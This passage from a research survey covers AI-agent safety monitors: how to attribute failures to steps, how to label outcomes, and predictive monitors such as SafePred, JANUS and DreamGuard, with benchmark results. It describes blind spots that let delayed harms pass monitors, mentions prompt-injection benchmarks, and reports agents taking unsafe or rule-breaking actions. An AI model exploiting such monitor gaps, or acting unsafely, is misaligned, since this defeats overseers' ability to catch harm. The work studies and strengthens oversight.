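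A commenter on the proposal asked whether the oracle should judge outcomes or decisions. The proposal assumes that some ways of behaving avoid catastrophe in every environment. This is false if the oracle looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, because some environment will produce a catastrophe however the agent behaves. Either the environment must be limited, or the oracle must also consider the agent's actions. The commenter suspected that the second option amounts to asking whether the actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad.

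That question again requires foresight, and it resembles the one a court asks when deciding whether a harm was foreseeable. But someone who judges the agent's action after watching a simulated break-in doesn't have to think of intruders unprompted. They only have to decide how likely a break-in was and whether the agent should have allowed for it.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A developer who knows that a run ended badly may still not know which action to label "block". In a run of 120 steps with one fatal mistake, labelling every step as bad would mislabel 119 of them. Researchers have therefore studied how well people and models can find the step that caused a run to fail.

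Papers differ on which step to blame for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* blames the earliest decisive error, which is the first mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed, provided that every later step was also correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. Under this definition, if one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, the checker gets the blame.

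The choice between these rules affects what a monitor learns. Suppose an agent deletes logs that a nightly backup should have copied, and the backup program does not detect that it has copied nothing. The first rule attributes the harm to the deletion, while the second may attribute it to the backup. A monitor trained on labels from the second rule would then learn to allow the deletion.

Experts often disagree even when they share a definition. For the 2025 study, three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, first-round agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks that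 averaged 120.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, doubt that the question of which step caused a failure usually has a single right answer. They let three experts flag as many steps as they liked. All three flagged only 16.2% of the steps that anyone flagged, and 56.1% had just one vote. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web or write code first.

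Models do worse than people, particularly on long records. In the 2025 study, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. Later models have improved on this. Qi and colleagues asked seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find the critical step. The best reached 52.5% on the customer-service tasks but only 17.4% on the long coding tasks. Tracking whether each error was later repaired raised the coding score to 24.4%. All these models are several releases old, so current ones may well do better.

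*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared various methods on short runs, where choosing a step at random is right about 12% of the time. The methods' accuracy ranged from 5% to 45%, so some were worse than guessing.

According to In and colleagues, such tests are unfair to models because they mark reasonable alternatives as wrong. The researchers instead scored each model on how closely its ranking of suspicious steps matched the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.44 out of 1 on the longer runs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Models look better under this scoring, but a developer still has to decide which of several plausible steps to label.

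Finding the mistake that made a run fail is hard for two main reasons. First, failed runs contain many mistakes that don't matter. In a sample of 50, Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 errors per run, and the agent later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't critical. Second, a plausible early mistake leads to error messages and failed retries that look much worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". As a result, methods that judge each step separately tend to place the blame too late.

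Late blame is especially harmful in a monitor's training data because it is a consistent error, which the monitor will copy. The monitor would then allow the action that led to the failed retries and flag the retries instead, perhaps when it is too late to prevent the harm.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for this by using a language model's internal attention to estimate which earlier steps each later step draws on. They then count suspicion of a later step against the earlier steps it draws on. With a nine-billion-parameter model, their method found the decisive step in 47.6% of short runs from the 2025 collection, but in only 23.2% of one set of runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

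### Running the events again

Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the method identified that step 17% of the time when it was given only what the agents had written, and about 30% of the time when it was also given their inputs and how the system was set up. Re-running the system from suspected steps raised accuracy to 33%.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that finding the cause of a failure requires re-running the system, because nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence from a finished record alone. They propose restoring the system to a saved state, changing only the suspected cause and seeing what happens. They cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before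 each one, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier fixes. The comparison measures a delayed harm directly, so nobody has to guess which earlier change caused it.

It is hard to restore a state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. The differences never changed the final results in this test. A real company is much harder to restore because it includes customers, employees and possibly an intruder.

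Another approach is to cause failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the error made the run fail. Researchers therefore know from the start which step caused each failure. But they can insert only the kinds of error they have thought of, and they may not think of deleting old logs as an error.

A developer can also label whole histories by how they ended, without choosing a step. The hospital and driving studies described earlier used these labels to estimate how dangerous each situation was. The fatal step is then where the estimated danger jumps. This method requires many histories that ended badly, which hospitals have and driving simulations can supply.

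### From outcomes to a decision rule

Labellers who know that an action ended badly may condemn it even if it was reasonable at the time, because of the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found in their flood experiment. If developers collect labels only after disasters, their monitor will learn to block the kinds of action that preceded them, including much ordinary work.

The problem is much smaller if the data also includes the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent deletes similar logs 1,000 times, and in 20 cases somebody later needs them badly. Labellers who judge purely by results mark 20 deletions "block" and 980 "allow". Each label depends partly on luck, but a monitor trained on all of them learns to give such deletions a score of 0.02, which is the actual chance of harm. A monitor trained on vetoes would instead learn how often people object to such deletions.

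A developer can then apply Learned Hand's formula. If a block costs $1,000 and the chance of harm is 0.02, blocking is worthwhile whenever the harm would cost more than $50,000. The threshold of 0.5 that works for copying human decisions would be far too high here. This method doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular deletion was blameworthy, but someone still has to trace the 20 harms to the deletions that caused them.

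Real catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to collect as training examples. If one action in 100,000 leads to disaster, collecting ten examples takes about a million actions and ten disasters. Labels from real events are also delayed, so if the harm takes six months to appear, its label can't be used to prevent the same action during those months.

Training on smaller late harms might sometimes teach a monitor to guard against a catastrophe it has never seen. For example, a monitor that learned to keep old logs because companies often need them to settle billing disputes would also preserve them for a break-in investigation, even if its training data included no break-ins. This won't work for an action whose only late harm is the catastrophe itself.

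## Monitors that forecast consequences before judging

A monitor can learn from labels given after the consequences only if the harm happens first, at least in a simulation. Another remedy is a predictive monitor, which forecasts the consequences when the agent proposes an action and then judges them, whereas a reactive monitor judges the action from what it has observed so far. If overseers miss late harms mainly because they don't think of them, a good forecast could alert the judge to the harm in time.

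### Running an imitation monitor on imagined states

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a direct version of this idea. They kept the Blocker from the 2017 Atari experiments, a classifier that copies a human's decisions, and added a learned model of the environment. Before the agent acts, their system uses the learned model to imagine where the agent's current policy would take it over the next C steps, and runs the Blocker on every imagined step. The risk score is

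p = the largest value of B(ŝ_c) for c = 1, 2, …, C,

where ŝ_c is the state imagined c steps ahead and B is the Blocker's estimate that reaching it is a catastrophe, averaged over several copies of both models. If p is above a threshold, a planning program chooses a different action.

One of their tasks shows how far ahead a monitor must forecast. A simulated puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version it can stop at once, so looking one step ahead is enough. In the hard version its top speed is 0.025 units per step and it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping takes about 12 steps. The puck travels 0.025² / (2 × 0.002), or about 0.16 units, while braking. At top speed it would cover that distance in about six steps, so a monitor that looks fewer than six steps ahead may detect the collision too late for the puck to stop. Xu and colleagues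 used ten steps, and the puck almost never entered the forbidden area.

For comparison, a second monitor used the same Blocker and planning program but checked only the current action. It protected the puck that could stop at once but failed on the slow-stopping puck and on three simulated robot tasks. The two systems also differed in how they explored and how they penalised the agent near obstacles, so looking further ahead may not explain all of the difference in results. But both systems protected the quick-stopping puck, where they looked equally far ahead, which suggests that it explains most of it. Looking further ahead than necessary added little safety.

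The labelling was easy because people marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe and didn't have to work out braking distances. It took about 0.1 seconds per label and three to five hours per task. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system that also combined a Blocker with a learned model, but used the model to plan rather than to show the Blocker imagined states.

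So the learned model predicts the consequences, and the human only has to recognise a catastrophe in the prediction. That is much easier than foreseeing one, but it still relies on the human's idea of what looks dangerous. If the predicted future contains only a disk with more free space, a Blocker trained on human labels will still allow the log deletion.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a judge blocks 95% of actions when the harm is visible and 4% when it isn't. If q is the chance that the forecast includes the late harm, then

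chance of a block = 0.95q + 0.04(1 − q).

With q = 0.5, the monitor blocks about half of the actions that lead to late harm. For the Python upgrade, q could be close to 1, because the machine is certain to restart and a forecaster with knowledge of operating systems can predict what will happen when it does. For the deleted logs, the chance of a break-in is still 2%, so a forecaster that generates one realistic future has q = 0.02, and the monitor has just under a 6% chance of blocking the deletion. A forecaster that always gives the most likely future would leave out the break-in, so q = 0 and forecasting doesn't make a block more likely.

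### Forecasts checked against written policies

Web pages and operating systems are much harder to model than a sliding puck, so newer systems use language models as forecasters. For SafePred, released in February 2026, Chen and colleagues give a language model the current screen, the proposed action, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. The model predicts how the screen will change and whether, in the long term, the action will help the task, obstruct later steps or do something irreversible. It then lists any policies the predicted outcome violates, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must propose a different action.

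The long-term prediction is a single verbal judgment. Chen and colleagues chose this over forecasting each step in turn because errors accumulate and the forecast drifts from reality. If a forecaster gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils the rest, a ten-step forecast is right about 60% of the time and a forty-step forecast about 13%. Predicting the outcome directly avoids this buildup, but it leaves no intermediate steps to check, and it's hard to say how far ahead the prediction reaches.

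The written policies replace a labeller's sense of danger, so the monitor depends less on what a busy person notices, although somebody still has to write a policy that covers the harm. SafePred's one general policy against long-term risk requires every action to serve the user's goal. An agent that deletes old logs after a request to free disk space satisfies it. The forecaster's instructions list file deletion as an example of an irreversible change, so its forecast may well include the fact that the logs can't be recovered, but the risk score depends only on which policies the action violates.

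Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of risky computer work, and on WASP, where web pages contain hostile instructions. SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP. HarmonyGuard, a reactive monitor that also uses written policies, reached about 93% on both. Agents also completed more tasks with SafePred than with HarmonyGuard.

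There is much less evidence about late harms. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, using criteria such as whether an action makes later problems harder to detect or audit. The agent already followed the policies in 41 of them without a monitor, and SafePred raised this to all 44. A generic safety warning in the agent's prompt also raised it to 44, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. The paper gives SafePred a 35% completion rate on these tasks, but this appears to be the rate for all 100. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with ten without a monitor.

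Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks are "primarily designed around immediate safety violations" and don't represent delayed or cumulative harm. Even in the 44 tasks, a language model judged whether the agent had broken a policy, and the test did not run long enough to show any later damage.

### Training a monitor to forecast

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to make forecasts that help it judge. It gives an example much like the Python upgrade. An agent sets up software that calculates lighting for a video game and relies on a particular graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to update the driver so that it can train a model, but the update would break the lighting software. To prevent this, a monitor has to take the earlier setup into account when it forecasts what the update will do.

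Language models simulated all the training data, inventing the tasks, playing the agent and making up the result of every tool call. GPT-5.5 then labelled partial runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened next in each. This produced 75,180 examples: 34,100 safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe. The monitor is therefore trained on a model's judgments instead of human vetoes, but the data shares a limit of outcome-based labels, because if a simulated run ends before the harm arrives, the harm is missing from what GPT-5.5 labels.

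A single model with eight billion parameters learns to forecast and to judge. During training it writes eight forecasts for each partial run and makes eight judgments from each forecast. A judgment earns most of its reward for matching GPT-5.5's label. The reward for a forecast is

½ × (its similarity to what really happened next) + ½ × (the average reward of the judgments based on it).

The second half of the formula discourages forecasts that are accurate about trivial things but leave out the one tool call that matters. Xiong and colleagues found that both halves were useful, and that performance fell sharply when they trained forecasting and judging separately.

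Their most relevant test uses 570 tasks from LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks in which the request can be innocent and the risk may come from delayed consequences.

| Monitor | Share of tasks with an unsafe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Best reactive guard model | 0.323 |
| JANUS, trained without forecasting | 0.211 |
| JANUS, trained to forecast but judging without a forecast | 0.163 |
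| JANUS | 0.075 |
| JANUS, given the true future | 0.053 |

The best reactive guard was Qwen3-8B, the model that Xiong and colleagues started from, so the table shows what their training added. Training without forecasting lowered the unsafe share by 0.112, a little under half of the improvement over the reactive guard. Forecasting lowered it by another 0.136, removing almost two thirds of the unsafe outcomes that remained. Perfect forecasts would have lowered it by only another 0.022, because the monitor sometimes allowed an unsafe action even when it had a correct forecast.

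These results don't include false alarms on LPS-Bench, where a monitor that stopped every task would get a perfect score. Results from another benchmark, AgentDojo, are somewhat reassuring. The agent completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks both with JANUS and with no monitor, but only 52.6% with the version trained without forecasting. However, those tasks differ from the ones in LPS-Bench, and the researchers trained each version only once.

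JANUS also did much worse when it could read less of each run. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of tasks still ended unsafely when it read only the first quarter, compared with 27.9% when it read half and 15.1% when it read three quarters. One of the reactive guards did better with only the first quarter, at 33.2%. If the choice that causes the harm comes early, much of the evidence JANUS relies on may not exist yet.

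The deleted logs would be a difficult case for JANUS. It is instructed to predict what the agent is most likely to do next and what the immediate outcomes will be, using only the request and the run so far. For the log deletion, a good forecast would be that the agent will remove the files and report how much space it has freed. It would not mention an unlikely break-in months later. Even if JANUS did flag a risk, it would probably choose "potentially unsafe", and in these tests only "unsafe" stopped an action.

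### Holding an action when risk has built up

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) has a middle option designed for cases in which several ordinary actions add up to a dangerous one. For example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

DreamGuard makes its forecasts in numbers rather than words. It keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run, predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, and calculates two scores from the prediction. The first estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the second whether the run is heading towards a hazard. DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it combines the first score with the long-run and recent averages of the second, and holds the action if the result exceeds another threshold.

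DreamGuard's running averages are meant to catch a gradual buildup of risk that a monitor judging each action separately would allow. Holding an action is also useful in uncertain cases. In the tests, a hold ended the run, but an operator could instead use it to consult a person or to have the agent copy the logs before deleting them. DreamGuard doesn't suggest safer actions itself.

However, its training labels mark only the hazardous action and the few steps before it as risky. For the score that tracks building risk, the hazardous action and the step before it both get a target of 1. Going further back, the next two steps get 0.51 and 0.26, and all earlier steps get 0, the same as steps in a harmless run. An action that makes a disaster inevitable ten steps later therefore gets a target of 0, which trains the monitor to treat it as safe.

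Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, and tested it on held-out runs. It intervened before the hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, 3.63 steps early on average, and stopped 3.7% of the safe ones. These percentages would fit one miss and one false alarm in 27 runs of each kind, so the test was probably small. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of mostly immediate hazards that it had not trained on, DreamGuard gave an early warning in only 34.8% of the unsafe runs.

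Several monitors were also tested on a live agent limited to six steps, with 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, the agent stayed safe in 35 of the unsafe cases and completed 47 of the harmless ones. With TS-Guard, a reactive monitor, it stayed safe in 32, three fewer, and also completed 47. With SafePred, it stayed safe in 20 and completed 35. This was a much weaker result than in SafePred's own paper, which suggests that success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on another. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per decision, while SafePred took more than seven seconds.

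### Why forecasting monitors score better

A monitor that makes forecasts may score well for reasons unrelated to how accurate the forecasts are. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested separately whether forecasts help agents, whether they are accurate and whether their content matters. The study used a general set-up modelled partly on SafePred, so its results don't directly measure JANUS or DreamGuard.

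To test whether forecasts help, they compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast and ignore it, and agents behind a gate that blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high. The agents did digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The table compares no forecasts with the gate. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks completed safely.

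| Agent | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate made all four agents safer on digital tasks but helped only one of them on household tasks. Agents with a gate used about 850,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) per digital task, 6.3 times as many as agents without forecasts. On household tasks, they used about three times as many.

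Optional forecasts helped much less than the gate. On digital tasks, safety fell for two of the agents and rose slightly for the other two. The agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of these tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the rate at which this made an unsafe action safe never exceeded 20%. Much of the gate's benefit therefore seems to come from stopping actions, and little from what the agent learns from the forecast.

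Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven models on recorded runs. Given the situation and the proposed action, each model predicted whether that action or the agent's later actions would break a safety rule. The models often missed a larger share of the risky actions at later steps than at the first, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed.

A forecaster can make these misses and still have high overall accuracy, because risky actions are rare. The monitor in the earlier invented example similarly agreed with 97% of the human labels but stopped none of the delayed harms. A company that chose its forecaster by overall accuracy could easily pick one that misses most late harms.

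The share of risks found declined unevenly, and a few models did about as well at later steps as at the first. Some of the decline may be unavoidable. To predict whether the agent's fourth action will be dangerous, a model must predict the action itself, and a reasonable prediction counts as wrong if the recorded agent did something else. Predicting each step in turn was not consistently better than predicting the later step directly.

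To test whether the content of forecasts matters, Zhao and colleagues corrupted them in five ways and compared the results with those of the normal gate. When they replaced each explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The higher safety score does not show that the forecasts were useless, because four of the five corruptions spoiled only the explanation and left the verdict of risky or safe unchanged. The gate could still stop the same kinds of action, but the agent lost advice on how to finish the task safely, so it finished less often. Gemini became less safe when its explanations were missing or garbled, so they evidently mattered for that agent.

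The fifth corruption reversed the verdict, so the gate stopped actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored the maximum of 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence of foresight unless the same test also measures how much useful work the agent does. This is why the missing false-alarm figures for JANUS matter.

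The researchers also replaced the forecast with the real result of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. This made Gemini much safer, raising its score from 72.2 to 82.4, but barely changed Qwen or GLM. The real result shows an action's immediate effects, but not what the action will make possible later.

Two recorded runs show other ways a forecast can fail. In one, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report it had prepared. The forecast showed no risk, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. In the other, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip first, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring the water again, the strip was still live, but the forecaster put the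 risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the action.

### How far ahead the tests go

None of these tests comes close to a harm that arrives after months or after forty further steps.

| Work | How far ahead | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Up to ten steps | A simulated puck or robot hits an obstacle or crosses a boundary |
| Chen and colleagues (SafePred) | One verbal forecast of no fixed length | The agent breaks a written policy |
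| Xiong and colleagues (JANUS) | The agent's likely next actions, in a short paragraph | The agent does something unsafe |
| Lin and colleagues (DreamGuard) | 3.63 steps on average on SafetyDrift, and live runs of at most six steps | The agent takes a hazardous action |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to five actions after the proposed one | The agent's action breaks a safety rule |

All the tests with language-model agents count harm when the agent does something wrong. A reactive monitor can often prevent the harm by recognising the last action before it, so an early warning helps in these tests but often isn't necessary. The exceptions are actions like the driver update, which look harmless but break something the agent or its user relies on. LPS-Bench is meant to cover such risks, so the JANUS results are the best evidence that forecasting would help with the Python upgrade.

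Outsiders appear in many of the tests, but mostly as attackers who try to mislead the agent. In a typical attack benchmark, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the test measures whether the agent carries them out. In the deleted-logs example, by contrast, the agent deletes the logs before the intruder arrives.

AgentLAB, one of the benchmarks used to test JANUS, comes closer because its attackers respond to the agent over several turns, so an outsider makes choices after some of the agent's actions. But unlike the intruder in the log case, the attacker still needs the agent to carry out the harmful action, which gives the monitor another chance to veto it. None of these papers describes a test in which an agent finishes an ordinary task and an outsider later chooses to do something that makes the result harmful.

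Such a test would have to reward forecasts of unlikely events. A monitor that correctly predicts the most likely future will be right about the deleted logs 98 times in 100 and still fail to protect them. It would do better to forecast who might need the files later and what would happen without them, then weigh the chance of that harm against the cost of keeping the files. The test should also include the same deletion at a company that has another copy of its logs. If a monitor blocks the command at both companies, it may have learned only to block deletions.
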